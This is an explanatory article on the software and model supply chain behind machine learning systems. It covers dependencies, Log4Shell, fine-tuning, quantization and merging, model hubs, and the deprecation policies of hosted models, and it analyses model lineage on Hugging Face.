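# The supply chain of machine learning models: code, datasets, base models and the models derived from them

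## How software is assembled from other people's parts, and how models are made

A machine learning model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus the code that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights by feeding the model many examples and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch. Very few people who use models train one from scratch. Most download a model that someone else trained, often one that another person has since altered, and run it with code that others wrote. A model's supply chain consists of the program libraries, datasets and earlier models it depends on, and the people and sites that passed them along. Programmers have relied on other people's code for decades, and most of the vocabulary for describing supply chains comes from them.

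### Packages, versions and the records that go with them

Programmers share reusable code in packages, which anyone can download from a public registry. Each package does one job, such as sending email or drawing a chart. A package that a program needs is a dependency of that program. For example, a clinic's booking system may use an email package, which uses an encryption package, which uses a package for arithmetic on very large numbers. The email package is a direct dependency because the booking system's developers chose it and added it to the system's list of dependencies. The other two are transitive dependencies. They are included because the email package needs them, and the developers may never have heard of them.

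Every release of a package has a version number, usually with three parts, such as 2.15.0. Maintainers raise the first part when a change may break programs that use the package, the second when they add a feature, and the third when they fix a bug. A developer can ask for one exact version or a range, and a tool then finds a set of compatible versions. The tool records the result in a lockfile, which lists every package, direct and transitive, with the exact version in use. Lockfiles usually also hold a hash for each package. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if even one byte of the file changes.

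A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but not who made it. A signature ties the file to whoever holds a particular secret key, though a signed file can still be bad. With a reproducible build, anyone can run the published source code through the same tools and get a byte-for-byte identical file, so a mismatch is grounds for suspicion. A supplier can also give its customers a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components in a product.

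### Log4Shell

Knowing what is in the list matters when something deep in it turns out to be broken. Log4j is a free Java package, maintained by volunteers, that keeps a program's log, the running record of events such as logins and errors. In its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, traced the fault to a feature that the volunteers had accepted in 2013. The feature let a log message contain a lookup, an instruction to fetch something from a server named in the message. Programs log text that strangers type, such as login names, so a stranger could type a lookup that pointed to their own server, and the program would fetch code from there and run it.

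An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, and the maintainers released an upgrade the next day. The flaw, soon known as Log4Shell, scored 10 out of 10 for severity in the US government's vulnerability database.

The hard part was finding Log4j. Nobody had a list of its users or of the products that contained it, and the Board describes firms scrambling to find out where they used it. Google (2021) counted over 17,000 affected packages on Maven Central, the main public registry for Java, or roughly 4% of all packages there. Most packages in such a count depended on Log4j only indirectly, through other packages. Google's first tally also included packages that used only a companion component later ruled harmless. In that tally, the flaw was more than one level down the chain of dependencies for over 80% of packages,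 five levels down for a majority, and as many as nine levels down for some.

Faults deep in a chain of dependencies take longer to repair, because maintainers have to fix the deepest package first and then work upwards. This was worse in Java because developers usually name one specific version of a dependency, so a fix often moves up only when the maintainer at each level changes the version named. Google contrasted this with npm, the JavaScript registry, where developers commonly specify an open range of versions and the next build picks up the fix automatically, along with any new fault.

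One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability. The organizations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j. The Board also spoke to groups representing organizations that used bills of materials, which should show where a component is used, and none reported having found Log4j with one. The lists lacked version information, and their fields varied too much for software to read them reliably.

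The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though nobody had collected the figures needed to be sure. The better reasons for knowing what a program contains are the effort of finding out in a hurry and the length of time the flaw remains where nobody looks. In 2025 developers downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times, according to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, and about 13% of those downloads still had the flaw. Sonatype later put the number of flawed downloads that year at 42 million. It sells tools for this problem, but it also maintains Maven Central and so can count the downloads.

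### From collected text to a 4-bit file

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that drafts replies to patients' questions and runs on the hospital's own machines, so that patients' messages never leave the building. It finds a 4-bit copy of a medical chatbot on a public site. A volunteer made the copy from a chatbot that a university group had built by fine-tuning an open base model. A company had trained and published that base model, which has eight billion weights.

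The company's work began with data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the usual steps. Engineers import raw material from web crawls, purchased feeds or their own systems, label it where the training needs labels, and filter out junk and duplicates. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads. The model has to keep the same tokenizer, because its weights work only with the numbering they were trained on. Outside data sources, however, can change without notice. If a crawling service changes how it removes duplicates without announcing a new version, the next dataset will differ even though nobody at the company chose to change it. Some teams guard against this with tools that save a dataset as a numbered snapshot, so that they can specify which version a training run uses.

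What happens from there on is a matter of a few operations, with very unequal costs.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Rough cost for a model of eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, books, code, purchased or in-house records | A cleaned dataset, often a tokenizer | Varies enormously; mostly labour, storage and licences |
| Training a base model | 15 trillion tokens, a tokenizer, training code | Weights, 16 gigabytes | 500,000 chip-hours, $1 million |
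| Fine-tuning | A base model and a small dataset, here 50 million tokens | A full new set of weights, 16 gigabytes | 5 chip-hours, $10 |
| Training an adapter | The same | A small file of extra weights | Somewhat less, and on a smaller chip |
| Merging | Two or more models of the same shape | One set of weights, 16 gigabytes | Minutes on an ordinary server |
| Quantization | One model, sometimes with sample text | A smaller file, about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits | Minutes to a few hours on one chip |
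| Distillation | A teacher model's outputs and a student model | A retrained student | The price of the outputs, plus the training |

These costs are rough estimates. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the base model needs 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7 × 10²³ operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes about 500,000 chip-hours and costs about $1 million. A real project costs several times more because of failed runs, experiments and salaries. If the university group has 50 million tokens of medical conversation and trains on them three times, the same calculation gives five chip-hours and $10. Even if that figure is ten times too low, training the base model costs about 10,000 times as much, which is the main reason so many people start from a model that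 somebody else trained.

**Fine-tuning** repeats the procedure of the first training run on different material. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After the first run, the company's base model could continue almost any text. The university group wanted a narrower model, so it trained the base model further on 100,000 exchanges of about 500 tokens, each containing a patient's question and a good answer.

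The good answers are the expensive part. Suppose half came from doctors on a public advice site and the group had a larger commercial model write the rest. Training on the model's answers is a form of distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In the textbook form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers of a commercial service often get only the finished text, but training on that works too. At $10 per million tokens, 50,000 answers of 400 tokens cost $200, whereas paying doctors $5 an answer would have cost $250,000.

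Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, and the training program must keep several more numbers in memory for each one. This typically takes about 128 gigabytes in total, compared with 16 for the weights alone. Training an adapter avoids most of that extra memory use. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation, the base model's large tables of weights stay fixed. To adjust a large table, training fills in two thin ones whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin ones of 4,096 by 16 hold 131,072 in total, under 1% as many. The resulting file may be no more than a hundred megabytes, and it is useless without the exact base model it was trained for. The hospital could afford to train an adapter itself, for example on its own discharge letters.

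Merging models requires no training. The simplest method averages two models weight by weight. Another starts from the common base model *w₀* and adds a share of the changes made by each model's fine-tuning: *w₀* + *a*(*w₁* − *w₀*) + *b*(*w₂* − *w₀*), where *w₁* and *w₂* are the fine-tuned weights and a person picks *a* and *b* by trial and error. If the university group had found its chatbot accurate but curt, it might have merged it with a more talkative model from the same base. Experiments have found that merging often works. It works best when the models share a base.

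The volunteer quantized the chatbot, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the quantization program divides the weights into small groups, of 32 for instance, and stores one scale for each group. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 is stored as the whole number 2, and the program that runs the model reads it back as 0.2. This rounding introduces billions of small errors. Some methods first run sample text through the model to see which weights matter most and round those more carefully, which makes the sample text another input. The quantized file is 4.5 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a good desktop graphics card at the hospital.

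By the time the chatbot drafts its first reply, the hospital relies on:

- the 4-bit file, the volunteer who made it, and the quantization program with any sample text it used
- the university group's fine-tuned model and its 100,000 exchanges
- the doctors and the commercial model whose answers fill those exchanges
- the company's base model, its tokenizer and the 15 trillion tokens behind it
- the program that loads and runs the file, with all of that program's packages
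- the site that supplied the download

The hospital chose the file and the program that runs it, and perhaps gave some thought to the site. Everything else came with them. The ordinary code alone is extensive. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference set of 48 open-source projects that cover the whole path from gathering data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, totaling about 392 million lines of code. A hospital that only runs a finished model needs a fraction of that on its own servers, but the company, the university group and the volunteer each used some of the rest.

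### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

The site in the hospital's case is a model hub, a public site where people upload models and datasets for others to download, much as they do with code on a package registry. Hugging Face is the largest. By September 2026 it held more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used it. Huang (2026) gave these figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, when Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced that it would buy the company. The model figure counts uploads, a great many of which derive from other models on the site.

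Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its yearly revenue of $150 million, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. Nvidia still aims to close the deal in the first half of 2027, but regulators have yet to clear it, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026). In late October, Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that US Justice Department officials were asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals.

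Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to build on it or deploy through it. By its own count, Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the main place where people get open models, supply some of those models, and make many of the chips that run them.

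## What a machine learning model depends on

A dependency of a model is something the model needed in order to be made, or something it needs in order to run as intended. The hospital's chatbot could not have been made without the company's base model and the university group's 100,000 exchanges. It would still draft replies if both were deleted, or if Hugging Face closed, because the 4-bit file and the program that runs it are already on the hospital's machines. The same distinction applies to compilers, the tools that turn source code into a program a machine can run. A finished program no longer needs its compiler, though a faulty compiler can leave a fault in it.

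### Data dependencies before chatbots

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, describes prediction systems that take their inputs from other teams' databases and models. Technical debt is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper argues that dependencies on data build up this debt as readily as dependencies on code do, and are harder to find. Compilers can trace which pieces of code use which others, but few tools at the time could do the same for data.

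Suppose one team supplies a signal that always reads too high, and a second team trains a model on it. The model learns to compensate for the error. If the first team then corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating for an error that is no longer there, and its predictions get worse even though nobody has changed the model.

The engineers summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs together, so adding or dropping one can alter how much it relies on each of the others. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect. They also described teams that train a second model to correct the first one's output for a slightly different job, then a third to correct the second. Eventually nobody can improve the first model without making the whole system worse. If other teams read a model's output from a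 log file without its owners' knowledge, the owners cannot know what an update will break.

The paper is based on experience rather than quantitative data. The maxim is also too strong if taken literally, because adapters and merging would be useless if people could not change one aspect of a model and keep most of the rest. But people still usually follow the remedy that Sculley and colleagues recommended, which is to make a frozen copy of each dependency and move to a newer copy only after testing it. Sculley and colleagues warned that frozen copies go stale and that somebody has to maintain several at once.

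### Code, data, models and undeclared couplings

Those engineers could at least ask a colleague down the corridor. The hospital's dependencies belong to strangers, and they fall into four kinds.

| Kind | In the hospital's case | Matters for making or running | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Training scripts, the quantization program, the program that runs the file | Both, with different code for each | Lockfiles and package lists |
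| Data | 15 trillion tokens, 100,000 exchanges, sample text for quantization | Making | A description of the dataset, if anyone wrote one |
| Other models | The base model, and the commercial model that wrote half the answers | Making; also running, if the hospital uses an adapter | The model's page on the hub, if the uploader filled it in |
| Undeclared couplings | An adapter and its base, a search index and its encoder, a prompt and the expected format | Running | Usually nowhere |

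Cesarano and Monperrus say that two components have a coupling if they work together only as long as neither changes, and they point out that no package tool checks the couplings in the last row. Suppose the hospital improves its chatbot by training an adapter on the hospital's discharge letters, adding a search index so that the chatbot can consult treatment guidelines, and writing a small program that sorts the draft replies by urgency.

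The adapter fits only the exact weights it was trained for, and even a newer release of the same chatbot has different ones.

The search index depends on a second model, the encoder, which turns each guideline into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The encoder does the same with each incoming question, and the software fetches the guidelines whose numbers are closest. If the hospital changes the encoder but keeps the old index, the software compares numbers from two different models. In December 2025 Google gave users six weeks' notice that it would shut down its encoder text-embedding-004, and anyone with an index built on it had to encode every document again. When Google replaced the preview version of a later encoder in November 2026, it told customers that the new version used the same number space and that they could keep their indexes,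 according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

The sorting program relies on the prompt, the standing instructions that the hospital sends to the chatbot with each question, but nobody recorded this dependency. The instructions are to begin every reply with "urgent" or "routine", and the program sorts replies by that word. If a new version of the chatbot begins a reply with "Certainly", the program cannot sort it.

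The code row is by far the best mapped. Cesarano and Monperrus divide the software into four layers. The first three follow the order of the work, from gathering data to training to integration and inference, which means joining a model to its prompts and tools and running it. The fourth supports the other three and consists of operating systems, build tools, monitoring and chip drivers. The 48 projects they measured cover all four layers. They counted 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million belong to the projects themselves. The other 309 million, nearly four times as many, come from 11,508 transitive packages, which anyone who picks these projects gets without choosing them.

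The substrate makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, so most of the code in an AI stack is general-purpose server software. It still matters for security. In early 2026, attackers used the build machinery to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, an AI package.

No organization necessarily runs these 48 together. A language model suggested candidates for each role, and the researchers kept those with documented use in production. They undercounted packages in some respects because they did not follow the transitive dependencies of C and C++ projects and left out software that loads only at run time, such as drivers. More fundamentally, the measurement covers only code, the familiar part of the problem. Datasets, files of weights and couplings add no lines of code.

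### The argument that a model is just another package

A model on a hub has a name, a page, a revision history and often a licence, and a programmer can download it with a line or two of code. It is tempting to conclude that the tools that manage packages will manage models as well. The argument needs five premises:

1. People can list the model's parts.
2. People can read its contents and work out what it will do.
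3. The version number shows what sort of change to expect.
4. Users can replace a faulty part and leave the rest alone.
5. When two parts do not fit together, something visibly breaks.

Most of a model's parts could be listed, since whoever trained it knew at the time what went in, but few people write the list. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2.76% of the 1.8 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025 had a model tree, the site's record of what an upload descends from. About 15% of datasets had a data card describing them. The figure for models overstates the problem, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to record and nearly 400,000 of the entries were empty or invalid. Still, some 550,000 models had nothing but a name. The parts of ordinary software can also be listed in principle but often aren't, as the search for Log4j showed, though the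 list is missing more often for models.

A model's contents are harder to interpret than a package's. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts and configuration files, from trained artifacts, such as weights and adapters. People write the logic of a symbolic artifact, either directly or through a program, and a patient reader can work out what it does. The behaviour of a trained artifact is in learned numbers. Anyone can open the hospital's file and see that a certain weight is 0.2, but they can't work out from it what the chatbot will tell a patient with chest pain. Comparing the file with an earlier version doesn't help either, because ordinary fine-tuning changes billions of weights slightly.

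Nobody reads all 392 million lines of code, but engineers who suspect a particular package can read that package, which is how the lookup feature in Log4j could be identified as the cause. The line between symbolic and trained parts is also blurry. Cesarano and Monperrus count prompts as symbolic, and a prompt is plain text, but its effect depends on the model that receives it. Likewise, people can read every example in a dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it.

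A package's version number identifies a release and shows how much has changed. Hubs identify model versions well enough, although people often keep using a model's old name after quantizing it. Showing how much a model has changed is harder, because nobody knows in advance which answers a change in the weights will alter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. For the older GPT-3.5, accuracy moved by less than one point, but 27.9% of the answers changed.

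Some of that is chance, since these models can give different answers to the same question. When the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of answers differed for one version and 7.0% for the other. The rest came from the update. Package maintainers also misjudge their releases, and a supposed bug fix sometimes breaks other people's programs. But they can correct one function without changing a byte of the others, whereas no one who fine-tunes a model can guarantee that correcting one behavior will leave the others unchanged.

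Some faulty parts are easier to replace than others. The hospital can swap the program that runs the file, or its own prompt, in an afternoon. Whoever made a merged model can drop one ingredient and merge again in minutes, provided the other files still exist. Data is harder to replace, because no single set of weights holds what the model learned from a given example. If ten of the 100,000 exchanges turn out to contain dangerous advice, the university group has to fine-tune again for $10, the volunteer has to quantize again, and the hospital has to find out that it needs the new file. If the bad material is in the company's 15 trillion tokens, the company first has to retrain the base model, which costs $1 million. The new base model will also differ from the old one in unrelated ways, because nobody can repeat a training run exactly. A recall also requires a list of who is affected, which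 nobody had in 2023 when researchers found images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators.

Programs stop with an error when their parts have incompatible shapes, and so do models. For example, an adapter made for tables of 4,096 by 4,096 will not load onto tables of another size. But no error appears if the shapes match and the meanings differ. An old search index used with a new encoder of the same output size still returns documents, but less relevant ones. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a team whose system starts giving worse answers in the same fortnight that three people separately re-encoded the documents, tightened a safety filter and edited the prompt. Response times are normal and no program has reported an error. Unless the team recorded which version of each part produced each answer, it can only guess which change was responsible.

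Ordinary programs can also go wrong without stopping. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code that nobody had removed. But this kind of failure is much more common in language models, which normally produce a plausible wrong answer when something is off.

So a model's files can be identified like a package's, and its parts could be listed if people made the effort. The other premises fail for the weights and hold only for some of what surrounds them. The package tools are still worth keeping. Cesarano and Monperrus propose extending the lockfile to cover the whole assembly, recording which adapter goes with which base model and which index goes with which encoder. Software could then refuse to start a combination that nobody had approved. This would expose several mismatches that now go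 unnoticed, without anyone having to inspect the weights.

### Hard cases for the definition

By the definition, a fully fine-tuned model still depends on its parent, which is needed to make it but not to run it. The university group's chatbot contains a complete set of weights and runs without the company's base model. A tool that lists only what a program loads will therefore find an adapter's base model but miss that of a fully fine-tuned model. The hospital would not find the company in such a list, even though the company's training run accounts for nearly all the computing that went into the chatbot.

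It is harder to say whether a model depends on another model that only judged its training data. Suppose the university group had collected 300,000 exchanges and kept the 100,000 that a grading model scored highest. The chatbot would not have trained on anything the grader wrote, but it would have learned from a different selection if the group had used another grader, so the grader helped shape the chatbot. Cesarano and Monperrus go further and want a model's lineage to include the thresholds and tests its makers used to choose which candidate to release, since changing a threshold can lead them to release a different model even when the training stays the same.

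Tracing dependencies this way could continue indefinitely, since even the search engine that helped a doctor find the advice site affected what the model learned from. A workable limit is to count whatever the makers used to select or produce training material and could have recorded at the time. This includes the grader and the spam filter that cleaned the web crawl, but not the doctor's search engine. The limit is for keeping records, and someone investigating a particular fault might have good reason to look past it.

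Text from another model raises the same difficulty on a bigger scale. The university group knew which commercial model it was paying for 50,000 answers, so that model is clearly a dependency. The company that trained the base model knew less about its sources, because a web crawl picks up text from many models and hardly any of it is labeled. The dataset is a direct dependency, and the unknown models behind it are transitive ones, like the encryption package behind the clinic's email.

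Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain …* that such chains can loop, as when developers add a model's output to a dataset and train the model's next version on that dataset. The loop appears only when the versions share a name. Version 3 can depend on text from version 2 but not the other way round, so a record that lists versions separately has no loop. Such a record cannot include the models whose text nobody labelled, but the definition still counts them as dependencies, so no one will ever complete the list.

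### Hosted models and the case of GPT-4

With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and the customer sends in text and pays for the reply. If the hospital's chatbot passed its hardest questions to a hosted model, it would depend on that model to work as intended. The hospital would have no model file to hash, and the provider could change or withdraw the model.

By the summer of 2023 many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse, and a paper by Chen and colleagues seemed to support them. The researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The June version called almost every number composite, which gave it a score of about 50% because half the numbers were prime. Its average reply was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. GPT-3.5 improved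 over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

An earlier version of the paper had used only primes, on which GPT-4 fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noticed this flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version called nearly every number prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite. In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. The March version listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the paper had not shown a loss of ability. They argued that a model gets its abilities from the long first training run, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas providers fine-tune regularly and can change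 its behaviour each time.

The 84% comes from the revised paper, which added 500 composites, but this is a weak answer to the criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor had used composites with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, and said "prime" unless it was even or 5, would score just under 84% on such a test. That does not prove that the March version worked this way. The researchers read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But the score alone is not evidence that it could test for primes, so the drop is not evidence that GPT-4 lost that ability.

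Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction is little comfort to someone who has built on a hosted model. The better evidence in the paper concerns programming. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only and ran its answers unedited. With the March version, 52% of the answers ran and passed the tests. With the June version, only 10% did, mainly because it wrapped its code in formatting marks for display. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but it was much worse for any customer whose software ran its output directly. The reverse happened with a question-answering program that expected replies in a set format. The March version answered one question correctly but in the wrong format, so the program reported that it could not read the output.

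Chen and colleagues could compare the two dated versions of GPT-4 on prime numbers because OpenAI was offering both to developers at the time. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore mistaken in citing this as a case in which customers had no earlier version to go back to. But OpenAI did keep old versions for only a few months, and outsiders could not tell what had changed. The developer Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

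### Pinning and retirement in 2026

Asking for one exact version is called pinning, and providers now have written rules for it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that each model name refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the name is in use. The promise does not cover the software around the weights, such as safety filters and the code that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause small differences and are the most likely reason a pinned model starts to behave differently.

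Pinned versions also expire. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The notice period for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 61 days, from September 30 to November 30, 2026. Requests to retired models fail. The company has committed to preserving the weights of these models and hopes to make the models available again someday, but customers can't use them in the meantime.

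OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster schedule. It does not always give that much notice. On October 14, 2026, it announced that dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down only three months later, on January 14. Models that customers have fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers shut down along with their base model, whereas a downloaded model would keep working after its base model shut down. Customers will also be unable to fine-tune the replacement themselves from January 6, 2027, when OpenAI closes its self-service fine-tuning to new jobs.

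Google, by contrast, redirects requests for some deprecated models to newer ones in its Gemini service for developers. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and deprecated it on October 8, and requests that specify 3.7 now go to 3.8. On September 18 Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. By November 2 it had deprecated 2.5 Pro, and since December 1 it has sent those requests to 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot. Some requests written for older models may still fail because the newer model no longer accepts certain settings.

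Rerouting keeps applications running, and many customers will prefer that to an outage. Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, lets customers request a name that always points to the newest stable model, while requests to a pinned model cause errors once it reaches its retirement date. An error would be safer for the hospital, because a failed request can go to a nurse, whereas a rerouted one is answered by a model that nobody at the hospital has tested.

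## How models on public hubs descend from one another

No provider can retire or reroute a model that the hospital runs on its own machines, but the hospital may want to know where the model came from. On Hugging Face, people who upload a model can fill in a form to name its parent (the model they made it from) and label what they did as a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on testing such claims, says that descent on the hub runs "almost entirely on the honor system". Anyone can download all the forms, and several groups of researchers have used them to map the whole site.

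### Trees, chains and clusters

Such a map is a graph in which each model is a node and an edge runs from each parent to each model made from it. The edge is labeled with the operation used. In the hospital's case, a "fine-tune" edge runs from the company's base model to the university group's chatbot, and a "quantization" edge runs from the chatbot to the volunteer's 4-bit file. A model with no recorded parent is a root. A chain is a path from a root to a model with no children, and a cluster is a root with all its descendants.

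Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) describe a typical family of models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Its root is a language model in IBM's Granite 3.1 series, which had 146 descendants when they collected their data. Eighteen of these were its children, five of them fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, but the family reached five generations through them.

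The Granite family is a tree in which every model except the root has one parent, so only one path leads from each model back to IBM. A merged model has two or more parents and depends on all of them. It belongs to several clusters if its parents have different roots, and the number of paths back can grow very fast. Suppose someone merges two models in two different proportions, merges the two results in the same way, and continues for ten rounds in total. This produces 22 models, including the original two, and 2,048 paths from the last two models back to the originals. BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, a small text model, lists 65 parents, the most of any model. Its quantized copy lists the same 65, although quantization takes only one model as input.

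### The hub in June 2025

For *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues at Fudan University read the forms of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on June 25, 2025. They found 540,838 derived models, which together with their parents made up 31% of the hub's models and received 88% of its downloads.

The 49,648 models with at least one child (a model derived from them) make up under 3% of the hub but received about 82% of downloads. Derived models received about 15%. The two groups overlap, since a derived model can have children of its own. A popular model joins the graph of parents and children as soon as one person fine-tunes it, so the graph was bound to contain most of what people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of download records, found that only 7% of downloads went to models two or more rounds of derivation from their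 base.

| Operation | Derived models | Share of derived models | Share of chains in which it is the commonest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including adapters | 427,475 | 79.0% | 45.4% |
| Quantization | 100,564 | 18.6% | 6.1% |
| Merging | 12,799 | 2.4% | 48.5% |

The last column counts paths, not models, so merges can affect it heavily even though they are rare. Chen and colleagues found 1,008,871 chains with an average length of 6, and concluded that descent on the hub tends to be moderately deep. If every model had only one parent, each childless model would end one chain, and the same models would form 516,374 chains. Merging created the other chains, nearly half a million of them. A family that hobbyists merge repeatedly adds thousands of long paths to the average, while an ordinary fine-tune adds one short path. The average length is therefore a poor guide to the typical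 derived model, and over 95% of derived models have no children.

Merges are more common among models in public rankings. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

The Fudan group counted 40 steps in the longest chain, and Rahman and colleagues counted 39. The chain runs from Cohere's model Command R to a model called command-r-1-layer. Command R passes its input through 40 successive stages, called layers, so somebody seems to have removed one layer at a time and uploaded each result. The record labels every step as fine-tuning because the form has no label for removing layers.

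### The model with 32,497 children

In June 2025, the model with the most direct dependents was Qwen1.5-0.5B, with 32,497. Alibaba, a Chinese company, released this very small language model in early 2024. Chen and colleagues attribute the number to its small size and strong general abilities, but scripts probably account for more of it.

Its family is almost completely flat, with only 56 of the cluster's 32,554 members beyond the first generation. The cluster had also nearly stopped growing. It gained 25 models between March and July 2025, while the cluster of the image generator FLUX.1-dev gained about 10,000 and became the largest. One account on Hugging Face lists uploads named after Qwen1.5-0.5B, the larger Qwen1.5-1.8B and Google's gemma-2b, each with a time stamp in its name. According to the stamps, the account worked through all three models in about two minutes, and did so three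 times within 24 hours at the end of June 2024. A year later, those three were among the four models with the most children. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) attributes a spike in new derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam, which remained in the data even after models with very few downloads were dropped.

The number of models derived from a given model is a poor measure of how many people rely on it. Still, one account cannot explain tens of thousands of uploads, and some people surely chose Qwen1.5-0.5B on its merits.

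Rahman and colleagues instead found the most direct dependents for Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral, but counted only 1,093. These are 300 fine-tunes, 300 adapters, 300 merges and 193 quantizations. The three counts of exactly 300 suggest that their program stopped collecting at 300 models per label. Such a limit would also explain why they found 194,465 fine-tunes and adapters while the Fudan group found 427,475, although the two groups nearly agree on merges and quantizations.

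### Family resemblance

Laufer and colleagues asked a question borrowed from biology, whether related models resemble each other. They compared the metadata tags on each model's page, which give details such as task, language, licence and software library. They turned each model's tags into a list of numbers, giving rare terms more weight, and measured how closely the lists matched. They looked only at fine-tunes, which kept the families tree-shaped.

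Models from the same family were much more similar than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of them with the parent and only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can be more similar to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction.

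Laufer and colleagues suggest that fine-tunes of the same model resemble each other because of market pressure and developers' habits. For example, fine-tunes tend to list fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and their licences often drift towards looser terms. Shared software probably accounts for part of the resemblance, since people fine-tune with a handful of popular libraries that write tags and descriptions automatically. Similar pages don't show that the models have similar weights, because the weights of two fine-tunes trained on unrelated material will normally be further from each other than from the base model's.

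About two thirds of the 1.86 million models in the study had a model card, the page of text that describes a model. On average, a parent's card was roughly twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Documentation therefore gets thinner with each generation, although a child needs at least as much explanation as its parent because it inherits everything the parent had and adds another round of changes.

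### How many parents are missing

Rahman and colleagues reported that 2.76% of models have a model tree. This figure is close to the share of models that have children, and may measure that. It cannot be the share with a recorded parent, because their graph contains too many derived models (305,636).

An audit by Chen and colleagues gives a better measure. They randomly sampled 378 of the 24,686 models in the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two researchers independently looked up each model's origin in official documentation, and a third settled disagreements. In the sample, 177 models had a declared parent, and the declaration was correct for 172 of them (97.2%). The other 201 had no declared parent, but 79 of them were derived from another model. So 172 of the 251 derived models (68.5%) had a correct record.

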